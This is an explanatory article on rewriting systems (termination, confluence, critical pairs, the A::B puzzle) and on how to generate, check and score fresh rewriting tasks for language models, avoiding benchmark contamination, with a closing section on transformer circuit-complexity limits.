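# Symbolic Manipulation and Term Rewriting in Large Language Models, and How to Test Them with Freshly Generated Tasks

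## Rewriting systems, language models and leaked test questions

A rewriting system is a set of rules for replacing parts of an expression with other expressions. Students use one informally when they simplify a formula, replacing x + 0 with x and stopping when nothing more can be simplified. Computer scientists study rewriting systems and use them in computer algebra, automated theorem proving and programming languages. More recently, researchers have used them to test large language models. The tester gives the model the rules and a starting expression, asks for the result, and compares the reply with the output of a short program. The task requires almost no knowledge of the world, but the model must follow the rules exactly, often many times in a row. A program can also generate as many new questions as needed, which matters because the answers to many older tests have ended up in training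 data.

### Strings, terms and rules

A string is a row of symbols, such as `aabc`. A term is a nested expression in which function symbols, such as +, apply to smaller terms. The innermost terms are constants, such as 0, or variables, such as x.

A rewrite rule is an instruction to replace any part of an expression that matches a left-hand side with the corresponding right-hand side. For strings, matching is literal. For example, the rule ab → ba applies only where an a stands directly before a b (Kfoury, 2026, *String Rewriting Systems*). The A::B system, a well-known puzzle for language models, is a string rewriting system. In term rewriting, the left-hand side may contain variables, and a variable can stand for any term, however large, provided it stands for the same term throughout the rule.

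Addition makes a good first example. Endrullis, Kop and van Raamsdonk (2026), in *ISR 2026*, a set of slides for a summer school on rewriting, write the whole numbers as 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on, where s means "the number after". Two rules then suffice to add:

```
0 + y     →  y
s(x) + y  →  s(x + y)
```

The sum 1 + 2 is written as s(0) + s(s(0)). The rule for 0 + y does not match, because the term to the left of the plus sign is s(0). The rule for s(x) + y matches, with x standing for 0 and y for s(s(0)), and gives s(0 + s(s(0))). The rule for 0 + y now matches the part inside the outer s and replaces it with s(s(0)). The result is s(s(s(0))), which is 3.

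A redex, short for "reducible expression", is a part of an expression that a rule can replace. A derivation is a sequence of expressions, each produced from the previous one by a single rule application. The derivation for the sum above has two steps and ends in a normal form, an expression to which no rule applies.

Boolean expressions, whose values are true (T) and false (F), work the same way. *Rewrite Systems* (Dershowitz and Jouannaud, 1990) lists rules for them that include and(x, T) → x and xor(x, x) → F, where xor, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Because x is repeated in xor(x, x), the second rule applies only when both inputs are the same term. It does not apply to xor(T, and(T, T)) until the first rule rewrites and(T, T) to T. The expression is then xor(T, T), which the second rule rewrites to F.

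A single rewriting step involves finding a redex, working out what each variable stands for, and copying those terms into place without changing anything around them. None of this is hard, but a derivation of two hundred steps requires doing all three correctly every time.

### Why some systems give one answer and others do not

A system is terminating if no derivation goes on forever. The addition rules are terminating because every step either removes a plus sign or moves an s out from under one, and both can happen only finitely many times. The rule x + y → y + x is not terminating, because it turns 1 + 2 into 2 + 1 and then back into 1 + 2. Dershowitz and Jouannaud avoid this problem by leaving such laws out of the rules and treating reordered expressions as the same. A derivation can also go on forever without repeating itself. Kfoury gives a system with the rules ba → da, bd → db and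 ad → abb, under which `aba` grows into `abba`, then `abbba`, and so on. A string system always terminates if every rule makes the string shorter.

A tester needs rewriting not only to stop but also to give the same result whatever order the steps are taken in. Most expressions contain several redexes, and the rules do not determine which to replace first. In (s(0) + 0) + (0 + 0), a person can begin with either bracket and still end at s(0). But under two rules from Endrullis and colleagues, or(x, y) → x and or(x, y) → y, the expression or(T, F) can become either T or F, and both are normal forms. A tester who expected T and marked F wrong would penalise a correct use of the rules.

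The addition rules avoid this because they are confluent, meaning that whenever two derivations start from the same expression, further steps can lead both to a common expression. A system that is both terminating and confluent is called convergent, and in a convergent system every expression has exactly one normal form. Termination guarantees at least one. If there were two, confluence would require further steps from both to a common expression, but a normal form has no further steps. The question "what is the normal form of this expression?" therefore has one correct answer, whatever order of steps the person or model chose. Convergence also provides a test for equality, since two expressions are equal under the rules exactly when their normal forms are identical.

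### Critical pairs and Newman's lemma

Confluence is hard to check directly because it concerns every possible derivation from every possible expression. In 1942, Max Newman found a simpler test for systems that terminate. Newman's lemma states that such a system is confluent if it is locally confluent, meaning that whenever two *single* steps lead from one expression to different results, further steps can bring those results together.

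When a term contains two redexes, the choice of which to replace first is usually harmless. If they are side by side, the other can still be replaced afterwards. If one lies wholly inside a part of the term that a variable in the other's rule matched, replacing the outer redex may copy or delete the inner one, but a few extra steps make the results the same. Only an overlap, where two rules both require the same symbol, can produce results that cannot be rewritten to the same term. A critical pair is the two results of rewriting the most general form of such an overlap. A finite system has finitely many critical pairs, so a computer can list them all.

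Dershowitz and Jouannaud illustrate this with a row of black (B) and white (W) coffee beans and three legal moves:

```
BW → B      WB → B      BB → W
```

Every move removes a bean, so the game always ends, but the final row can depend on which moves are chosen. In WBB, the middle bean belongs to two possible moves. Replacing WB gives BB, which then becomes W. Replacing BB instead gives WW, where no move is left. BB and WW are the critical pair, and no sequence of moves leads both to the same row. The results can differ more on longer rows. WWBBWWBB, for example, can end as one white bean or six.

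Adding a fourth rule, WW → W, reduces the stuck row to W, so the two routes meet. The routes from every other overlap also meet, so the enlarged system is convergent. Donald Knuth turned this kind of repair into a general method, in which a critical pair that fails to meet indicates the missing rule.

If B means true and W means false, the four rules of the repaired game are the truth table of exclusive or, so the last bean is black exactly when the row began with an odd number of black beans. A solver can find the last bean's color by counting the black beans at the start, without making any moves. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the solver followed the rules.

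Newman's lemma requires termination. Take the rules a → b, b → a, a → c and b → d. Any two single steps from a or from b can be brought together, because it is always possible to go back and take the other step. Yet a can end at c or at d, neither of which can be rewritten further. The method in course notes by Giraudo (2026) is therefore to prove termination first, then list the critical pairs and look for a common result for each. Endrullis and colleagues show that this check always finishes with a yes or a no for a finite system known to terminate. A test designer can therefore use a program to confirm that each question has one answer before giving the test to any model.

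Unrestricted rewriting can express any computation. A string can encode the tape and state of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and each of the machine's moves can become a rule. Some questions about rewriting are therefore undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every case correctly. Two examples are whether an arbitrary finite set of string rules can turn one string into another, and whether every derivation under those rules stops. Kfoury notes that three rules are enough to make both problems undecidable, and in June 2026 still listed as open whether an algorithm can decide termination for systems with a single rule. These limits apply to any language model, however capable. Test designers can avoid them by using finite terminating systems, where only finitely many expressions are reachable from any starting point.

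### Tokens and chain of thought

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a vast amount of text, to predict what comes next. It does not work on letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, set out, training adjusts the network to make

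−Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

as small as possible. In words, the network should assign a high probability to each token that really occurred, given all the tokens before it. To produce text, the network computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats.

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so it helps to let the model write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before its final answer. For a rewriting task, the obvious chain of thought is the derivation, written one expression per line so that each new line needs only one rule application to the line above. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) proposes a similar account of how models cope with garbled text, in which the model first writes out a clean copy of the problem and then solves the copy. But in *SyntaxBench*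 (2026), a set of tests on character-level operations, written reasoning helped unevenly and sometimes lowered scores. With or without it, no model could reliably extract the text between two given positions. Those were mid-sized models with public weights, so the result is a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

Tokenization poses a particular problem for string rewriting, because a rule such as ab → ba applies to characters, while a tokenizer may pack `aab` into one token or split the text between the a and the b. *Say Anything but This* (2026) attributes to tokenization some of the failures that people put down to poor reasoning. Its probe asks models to substitute certain words and leave everything else unchanged, which is close to a one-step rewriting task. *SyntaxBench* also found that differences between English words and random strings, which researchers usually attribute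 to the familiarity of the words, depended on how the tokenizer split them. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), however, found that models cope well with text split into single characters because they reassemble the words internally. This may help less with a string like `abbab`, which contains no word to reassemble.

### Contamination

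Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It mostly affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Developers gather training text from nearly everything available. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe how people copy a newly published benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so leaving out the original file doesn't remove the copies. Nobody can undo the exposure, and the risk grows as a benchmark ages, as *M-GATE* (2026) points out. The same score on the same public test can therefore mean less for a model from 2026 than for one from 2023.

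*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test with their answers, in the original order and in one case with the original typing error. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, its GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four. That correction is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it also remembers. Leakage varied by model and test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only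 1.5 points on average, and none of the four models reproduced a complete item from MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

Keeping a test private prevents leaks but makes independent checking difficult. Replacing the questions regularly takes a lot of work and, as Al-Lawati and colleagues observe, makes results harder to compare over time. Using recently published material does not guarantee that a test is free of leaks either, according to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026).

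### Changing an old question and generating a new one

Rewording leaked test questions works poorly as a remedy. In *CleanScore* (2026), a model answered 46% of 100 leaked questions correctly before it was trained on them and all 100 afterwards. After the training, it also answered 98 of 100 reworded versions correctly.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect with tighter controls. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks offered four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Unexposed models scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost the same when the tasks were paraphrased, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when they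 were restructured more deeply. This is expected, because the reworded tasks kept their old answers, so whatever the model had stored about those answers still helped.

A better defence is to change a question so that its answer changes too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 coding tasks with versions that had different requirements or starting code, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions. But the altered tasks may also be harder, so it is difficult to tell how much of such a drop comes from leaked questions.

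A generator is a program that produces new test instances and computes their correct answers, without starting from an old question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) mentions an early example, DyVal, which builds problems of adjustable complexity from networks of connected steps. Rewriting suits this approach particularly well. With only four symbols, there are 4³⁰ strings of length 30, which is more than a billion billion. A program can pick one at random and apply a convergent set of rules until no rule applies, which gives a question and answer that almost certainly appear in no training data.

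Training with rewards had raised the MATH-500 score of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when the rewards were random or wrong, which is strange if the model was learning to reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether contamination was the cause by repeating the training on freshly generated arithmetic problems of five and ten steps. Correct rewards produced clear gains, while random and wrong ones produced little or nothing, so the earlier improvement had come largely from remembered problems. Fresh problems rule out that kind of recall, but they don't rule out task-family practice, which is training on other problems from the same or a similar generator.

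## How to generate and score a rewriting test

Drawing a random string and rewriting it until no rule applies produces a fresh question, but the question may be flawed. The rewriting may never stop, the rules may allow two answers, or the string may already be in normal form, so that a model can answer by copying it. The generator has to handle these problems before any model is tested. The scoring program then has to credit every right answer and no wrong ones.

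### Drawing rules that stop

The generator first draws an alphabet, say a, b and c, and then a few rules over it. To make sure that rewriting stops, the designer needs a measure that every step lowers and that cannot keep falling forever. String length works if every rule's right-hand side is shorter than its left. To also allow rules that keep the length the same, the designer can compare strings by length first and alphabetically second. Any two different strings can then be ranked, so the generator can draw two at random and make a rule that replaces the larger with the smaller. Replacing part of a string with something smaller in this order makes the whole string smaller, and only finitely many strings are smaller than any given one, so rewriting must stop.

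Proving that rewriting stops takes more care with terms, because a rule can copy whatever a variable stands for. The rule x × (y + z) → x × y + x × z duplicates x, so the term may grow at every step. Rewriting with this rule does stop, but proving it requires a measure other than the term's size. Counting symbols is enough for the proof if every rule has fewer symbols on the right than on the left and no variable occurs more often on the right.

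A test can also use rules that may never terminate, if it asks for the expression after a fixed number of steps. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, did this with tag systems, which work on a queue of symbols. Each step reads the first symbol, adds the string that the rules assign to it at the end of the queue, and deletes the first m symbols. With m = 2, and D as the string for B, the queue BAEEC becomes EECD. Only one step is possible at a time, so there is no choice of redex. But tag systems with m above 1 are as powerful as unrestricted rewriting, so whether they halt is also undecidable. Wu and colleagues drew 100 systems with m = 2 and an alphabet of five symbols. The added strings had one to five symbols, and the starting queues had two to nine. They stopped each run after 30 steps, and 11 halted earlier.

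### Securing one answer

Suppose the generator has drawn these two rules:

```
1.  ab → c
2.  bc → a
```

Suppose the generator draws two rules, `ab → c` and `bc → a`. Both shorten the string, so rewriting always stops. But `abc` can become `cc` by the first rule or `aa` by the second, and neither result can be rewritten further. A critical pair check detects this conflict, and the generator can then discard the rules and draw new ones, or try to repair them. Adding `cc → aa` joins the two results but creates a new conflict at `bcc`, which can become `ac` or `baa`. Each repair may require another, so a generator that tries this needs a limit on attempts.

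The alternative is to keep the conflict and tell the model which step to take. An instruction such as "use the lowest-numbered rule that applies anywhere, at its leftmost match" makes `cc` the only right answer. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a library of 50 task generators, fixes the priority of both rules and positions in its rewriting task, so it can draw rules independently of each other.

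With convergent rules, the model may rewrite any redex it finds, but under a fixed order it has to search the whole expression for a higher-priority match before every step. A legal step taken out of order can then lead to an answer that the scorer marks wrong. Convergent rules are therefore better for testing whether a model can apply rules at all. A fixed order also tests whether the model can follow a procedure, but it is hard to tell from the final answer alone which kind of failure occurred.

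### Starting expressions and their answers

A simple way to get starting expressions is to draw them at random. A rewriting engine, which takes only a few lines of code, then finds a match, replaces it, records the new expression and repeats until nothing matches. If the rules are convergent, running the engine once from the left and once from the right is a useful check, because different final expressions would reveal a mistake in the engine or in the proof of confluence.

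Sileo and colleagues work backwards from a normal form, inserting redexes so that every question needs at least one rewriting step. The starting normal form is also the answer if the rules are convergent, but it may not be if they conflict. In the example above, take `aa` as the normal form and replace its second `a` with `bc`, undoing rule 2. The question is now `abc`, but the engine tries rule 1 first and returns `cc`. A generator that stored `aa` as the answer without running the rules would be wrong. For another task, on lambda terms (expressions that define functions without naming them), Sileo and colleagues run the reduction forwards and check that it reaches the normal form they started from.

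The engine's record also gives the length of each derivation. Random strings often need few steps even when long derivations are possible, so a generator should group its questions by derivation length and keep the same number in each group. It should drop expressions that are already in normal form, or keep a few and report them separately. Exchanging a and b throughout the rules and the string gives a question that looks new but has the same structure. To detect such duplicates, the generator can rename symbols in order of first appearance, which makes both versions identical, and then discard one.

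The balance of answers also needs checking. A Boolean expression evaluates to T or F, so a model that guesses gets half right, and if 80% of the answers happen to be T, a model that always writes T scores 80%. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes an earlier version of the same library, whose generator limits how often any one answer can occur in a batch.

### Difficulty settings

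Adding rules gives the model more left-hand sides to compare at each position. A larger expression has more positions to search and more text to copy without error. In nested terms, an inner part may have to change before an outer rule matches, as in the earlier xor example. A longer derivation gives the model more chances to make a mistake. When rules overlap, the choice of step matters unless the designer has shown that different choices can still lead to the same result. Unfamiliar symbols, such as ◇ in place of "and", remove any help the model gets from having seen the usual notation.

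These settings tend to be correlated. Longer strings usually have longer derivations, so lower accuracy on them could come from the extra copying or the extra steps. A designer can separate the two by comparing strings of the same length that need different numbers of steps. Depth and shape are similarly linked, because random growth tends to produce terms that are deep but very narrow. The 2026 generator of Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo has a "bushiness" setting that makes terms widen as they deepen.

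The library's first version, described in *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025), tied all of a task's settings to a single difficulty number, which could be fractional. When a setting had to be a whole number, the generator rounded at random, so a setting of 2.3 variables would mean two variables in 70% of questions and three in the rest. This is convenient for training, where difficulty should rise smoothly, but less useful in an experiment, because changing the number changes several settings at once.

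*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators, separates the settings by purpose. Difficulty settings control size, structural settings control properties such as the depth of a proof, and stylistic settings vary details such as variable names "without affecting difficulty". New names make no difference to a program that solves the task, but whether this is also true of a language model needs testing.

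### The A::B system in full

VictorTaelin, in *GPTs dumb*, a note on the code-sharing site GitHub, defined a small system that shows most of these points. It has four tokens, A#, #A, B# and #B. (These are the symbols of the puzzle, and a model's tokenizer may split them differently.) Whenever two neighbouring tokens have their # signs facing each other, a rule applies:

```
A# #A  →  nothing
B# #B  →  nothing
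A# #B  →  #B A#
B# #A  →  #A B#
```

Tokens with the same letter cancel, and tokens with different letters change places. VictorTaelin's example takes three steps:

```
B# A# #B #A B#
B# #B A# #A B#      A# #B became #B A#
A# #A B#            B# #B vanished
B#                  A# #A vanished
```

Rewriting always stops because each step lowers the number of out-of-order pairs, which can't go below zero. A pair is out of order when a token with its # last stands anywhere to the left of a token with its # first. A swap puts exactly one pair in order without changing the others, and a deletion removes at least the pair formed by the two deleted tokens. In the example, the count falls from four to three, then one, then zero.

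The count also limits the length of a derivation. It is highest when the first half of the tokens end in # and the second half start with #, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs for 12 tokens and 10 × 10 = 100 for 20. If the first half are all A# and the second half all #B, nothing cancels and the derivation takes that many steps.

Confluence is even easier to prove. Every left-hand side is a token ending in # followed by a token starting with #. Two left-hand sides could partly overlap only if the second token of one were the first token of the other, and that token would need a # on both sides. No token has a # on both sides, and no two rules have the same left-hand side. The system therefore has no critical pairs, and because it also terminates, it is convergent.

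Two redexes never share a token, so rewriting one leaves the other untouched, and the two steps give the same string in either order. All complete derivations from one string therefore have the same number of steps. This lets a generator sort strings by derivation length without specifying the order of rewrites, whereas in most systems the length depends on that order.

There are 4⁷ = 16,384 strings of seven tokens and 4¹² = 16,777,216 of twelve, but many are equivalent. Swapping A and B everywhere leaves the rules unchanged, as does reading the string from right to left and moving each # to the other side of its letter. Counting equivalent strings as one leaves 4,096 questions of seven tokens and about 4.2 million of twelve. VictorTaelin remarked in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, the rules of a prize contest for solving 12-token strings, that all the seven-token solutions would fit into a prompt.

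Some of these questions are trivial because the string is already in normal form, meaning that every token with its # first comes before every token with its # last. For n tokens, the boundary between the two groups can fall in n + 1 places and each token can carry either letter, so there are (n + 1) × 2ⁿ such strings. That is one in 16 of the seven-token strings and about one in 315 of the twelve-token ones. A log that abrasumente233 (2024) published from an A::B evaluator begins with such a string, with zero rewrites recorded. Long derivations are rare in a random draw. VictorTaelin puts the average for 12 tokens at six steps, far below the maximum of 36.

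Reasoning Gym includes A::B under the name "ab", with 10 tokens in its easy setting and 25 in its hard one. The longer length raises the number of possible strings from about a million to about a million billion, and the longest possible derivation from 25 steps to 156.

### A shortcut through A::B

You can find the answer to an A::B question without any rewriting. Ignoring the B-tokens, treat each A# as an opening bracket and each #A as a closing one, match them like ordinary brackets, and cross out the matched pairs. Do the same for the B-tokens, ignoring the A-tokens. The answer is the remaining tokens that start with #, in their original order, followed by those that end with #, also in their original order.

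This works because the rules preserve parts of the tokens' order. A swap always exchanges an A-token with a B-token, so the A-tokens keep their order among themselves, and so do the B-tokens. A deletion removes A# and #A only when they are neighbours, so they cancel like matching brackets, and the survivors are the unmatched tokens of each letter. Swaps also never exchange two tokens that have their # on the same side, so the tokens with # first keep their order, as do those with # last. In a normal form, the tokens with # first all come before the others.

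VictorTaelin's contest rules give this example:

```
A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#
```

Rewriting the string takes 12 steps (one deletion and 11 swaps). The shortcut is to work out which tokens remain. All seven A# remain because the string contains no #A. The single B# cancels the #B right after it, which leaves three #B. The answer is three #B followed by seven A#, and a program can find it in one pass.

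As in the exclusive-or game with the beans, a solver can answer an A::B question correctly without rewriting. If it worked out the bracket method from the four rules, it would have understood the system rather well, but we couldn't tell from its score whether it could carry out 36 steps in a row.

Designers should therefore try to solve their own generator's tasks with shortcuts before they use it. They can start with a simple program that copies the input, another that always gives the most common answer, and a third that only counts each symbol. Sileo and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which a simple predictor uses only features such as the prompt's words, length or formatting. If it scores well above chance, the generator needs changing. Finding more specific shortcuts, like the bracket method, takes some thought about what the rules preserve. It helps to report these programs'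 scores next to the models' scores.

If a shortcut turns up, the designer can draw new rules for every question so that no single shortcut works on all of them. The designer can also ask for the string after, say, five rewriting steps in a stated order, which a model cannot find by matching brackets. A third option is to require the whole derivation and score every line.

### Scoring the replies

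Most tests ask for the answer between fixed markers so that the scorer can find it in the reply. The scorer should ignore differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and count replies cut off at the length limit separately from wrong ones. Writing out 100 steps for a string of 20 A::B tokens takes about 2,000 A::B tokens, and usually more of the model's own tokens. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a set of 44 algorithmic tasks, estimates the length of a reply beforehand and shrinks the problem by a fifth at a time until the reply should fit within 85% of the model's limit.

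For a test of N questions, let n be the number of steps in the correct derivation of a question, and k the number of steps that the model gets right before its first error. The common scores are then:

```
final-answer accuracy  =  correct final answers / N
step accuracy at i     =  runs whose line i is correct / runs with at least i steps
still correct at i     =  runs with k ≥ i / runs with n ≥ i
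progress               =  average of k / n
pass rate              =  runs with k = n / N
```

Suppose a model makes four runs of ten steps each. One goes wrong at step 3, another goes wrong at step 6, and the other two have no mistakes. Three of the four are still correct at step 5, the average progress is 67.5%, and the pass rate is 50%. If the run that went wrong at step 3 still ends with the right string, final-answer accuracy is 75%. This can easily happen in A::B, where a model may delete an A# and its matching #A while there are still B-tokens between them. No rule allows that step, but the pair would have cancelled later anyway, so the final answer is still correct.

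Wu and colleagues used step accuracy, comparing each line with the correct queue at that step. They also combined the steps into one weighted average:

```
weighted accuracy  =  Σ wᵢ · ACC(i) / Σ wᵢ
```

ACC(i) is the step accuracy at step i. With weights wᵢ = 1, every step counts equally. With wᵢ = i, step 30 counts thirty times as much as step 1, which favours models that stay accurate for longer. Because 11 of their systems halted early, the later values are based on fewer runs, down to 89 at step 30.

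Comparing a reply with a stored derivation works for tag systems because each queue has only one successor. In A::B, two correct derivations may have different second lines, so the scorer has to check each line against the one before it by trying every rule at every position and looking for a match. Progress must also be defined in a way that doesn't depend on the route, which is simple in A::B because every legal step brings the string exactly one step closer to its normal form.

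### What length does to a score

Step reliability is the probability that a model carries out one more step correctly, given that all earlier steps were correct. If it has the same value p at every step, the probability of getting through two steps is p × p, and through n steps

```
P(no error in n steps)  =  pⁿ
```

The table uses three lengths from above, 6 steps (the average for 12 A::B tokens), 36 steps (the maximum for 12 tokens), and 100 steps (the maximum for 20 tokens).

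| Step reliability | 6 steps | 36 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 94% | 70% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step fails most 100-step questions. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the questions take. A 90% pass rate requires a per-step accuracy of about 98.3% if every question takes 6 steps, and about 99.7% if every question takes 36.

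Mixed lengths make this worse. At a step reliability of 90%, a test with equal numbers of 2-step and 34-step questions gives a pass rate of about 42%. A test of only 18-step questions has the same average length but gives 15%. Reports should therefore break down results by derivation length.

A constant p is only a starting assumption. Reliability may fall as the text grows longer, or rise as cancellations shorten the string, and a model that reviews its work may catch some of its errors. Plotting the share of runs still correct at each step on a logarithmic scale tests this assumption. If p is constant, the share falls by the same proportion each time and the plot is a straight line. A bend means that later steps are harder or easier than earlier ones.

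### How many questions a test needs

A generator can produce any number of questions, but each reply costs money, and many tests are small. If a model gets a share a of N independent questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

```
1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / N )
```

VictorTaelin's contest set its pass mark at 45 right out of 50. For that score, a is 0.9 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/50), or about 8 percentage points either way. This formula is rough when scores are close to 100%. Wilson's formula is more accurate and gives a range from 79% to 96%. With only 50 problems, luck matters a good deal. A model with a true rate of 85% would pass in about 22% of attempts, and one with a true rate of exactly 90% would fail in about 38%.

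Srivastava and colleagues gave most models 1,000 questions per variation of a task, which reduces the margin of error at 90% accuracy to about 2 percentage points. They gave proprietary models only 100, for a margin of about 6 points. In 2025, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo used 200 per task and difficulty level, for a margin of about 4 points. In their experiments on transfer between related tasks, Stojanovski and colleagues ran each model three times on the same 50 problems. Repeating a run averages out the randomness in the model's replies, but it doesn't reduce the margin of error from the choice of problems because it adds no new ones.

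The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. A hundred strings under one set of rules are not independent if the model has misread a rule, because the same mistake can affect many answers. The score then measures how well the model handles that rule set, and may not predict how well it handles others. Drawing new rules for each question, as Wu and colleagues did with their 100 tag systems, avoids this problem. Two models being compared should get the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

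### How general-purpose generators check their answers

Libraries with dozens of tasks can't rely on a proof of convergence, because most of their tasks have nothing to do with rewriting. Reasoning Gym requires that a program can check every answer, but a task can have many correct answers. Its documentation gives Rubik's Cube as an example. Each task therefore has its own scoring function. Reasoning Core passes the harder checks to outside programs, such as theorem provers for logic and algebra systems for equations. It also builds some problems backwards. To make a system of equations, it starts from a known solution and mixes the equations together at random. It then sometimes adds a contradiction, so the right answer is that there is no solution, or removes an equation, so the right answer is that there is more than one.

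In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues run a solver on each problem to find every assignment of values that meets the constraints. They skip problems with no solution and otherwise accept any solution the solver finds. The same method would also work for rewriting rules that are terminating but not confluent. The engine would follow every possible step and collect all the normal forms it reaches, and the scorer would accept any of them. For `abc` under the two rules above, both `cc` and `aa` would count as right. The number of routes grows quickly, so this method suits short expressions.

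Srivastava and colleagues also require more than 10¹⁵ possible instances per task. They calculate that a new instance then has less than one chance in a thousand of matching anything in a training set of up to 10¹² items. A::B reaches that size at 25 tokens. However, they used the same random seed, 42, in every experiment, and the seed determines all the generator's choices. A fixed seed lets others rebuild the same test and check the results, but the questions of a published run can leak like those of any other benchmark. A later tester should therefore pick a new seed and keep it private until the models have answered.

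None of this guarantees that the answers are correct. Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections, using language models to read the code and answer sample questions at the lowest difficulty. When a model disagrees with the stored answer to such an easy question, this often points to a mistake in the generator. People then reviewed the disagreements. The audit confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks, not including "ab", and in nine generators of SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't allow a fair ranking against their own library, because they had already corrected it in the same way.

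Several of the defects would be easy to repeat in a rewriting test. One Reasoning Gym scorer converted both the reply and the stored answer to Python truth values. Python counts any non-empty text as true, even the word "False", so every non-empty reply got full marks. Another task showed a negative base without brackets, as in −2², which by convention means −4, but stored the answer to (−2)², which is 4. A SynLogic generator evaluated chains of powers from left to right, although the notation it printed is evaluated from right to left by convention. For 2^3^2, that gives 64 instead of 512. In SynLogic's version of futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, the generator filled in the grid and then chose the signs at random. With four signs, only one stored solution in 16 can be expected to satisfy the puzzle.

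Reasoning Core now runs a few automatic checks on every generator. The scorer must give the stored answer full marks, reject at least some answers to other questions, and not crash on empty or garbled replies. These checks catch a scorer that accepts everything, but they would not catch the missing brackets, because the first check compares the stored answer with itself. Finding that kind of error requires a second solver that sees only the printed question, or a person who works through a few questions by hand.

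## What transformers can compute, in theory and as found inside them

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that use the same number of layers for every token they write, but a rewriting derivation can have any number of steps. Theorists have worked out which problems transformers can solve with a fixed number of layers and how much a chain of thought adds. Other researchers have examined the internals of trained models to see how they keep track of variables and rules.

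### One pass through the layers

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer first applies attention, which lets a position collect information from other positions by taking a weighted average of their vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. A model that answers without a chain of thought therefore has only one pass through all the layers to find the first token of its answer.

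Theorists compare such a pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n requires a family of circuits, one per length. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that a family can solve under these conditions:

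- The depth stays constant as n grows.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, each with any number of inputs (except NOT, which has one).

A MAJORITY gate outputs true when more than half of its inputs are true, so a circuit can use it to count. The smaller class AC⁰ is defined the same way but without MAJORITY gates.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that every number inside the network has at most about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, and that the feed-forward parts need little memory. The main work in a layer is adding up n numbers, which a constant-depth circuit with MAJORITY gates can do, so a fixed number of layers becomes a fixed number of such circuits in sequence. *Transformers in Uniform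 TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to transformers with much higher precision than real models use.

With lower precision, the limit is tighter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that one pass stays within AC⁰ if the transformer uses a constant number of bits and rounds after every addition. No AC⁰ family can compute whether the number of true inputs is odd. The last bean in the exclusive-or game depends on this, so such a transformer could not predict it in one pass for rows of every length.

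### Why Boolean formulas are harder

Simplifying a Boolean formula such as and(or(T, F), xor(T, T)) to a single T or F is a standard rewriting task. It is also among the hardest problems in the class NC¹. Circuits in this class have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to log n. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰. *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025) notes that most theorists believe NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but this is still an open question.

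Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC¹, meaning it is in the class and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into it. If TC⁰ circuits could evaluate every formula, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, no fixed transformer within the TC⁰ limit can simplify Boolean formulas of every size in one pass. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) states this result for transformers with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding each token's position.

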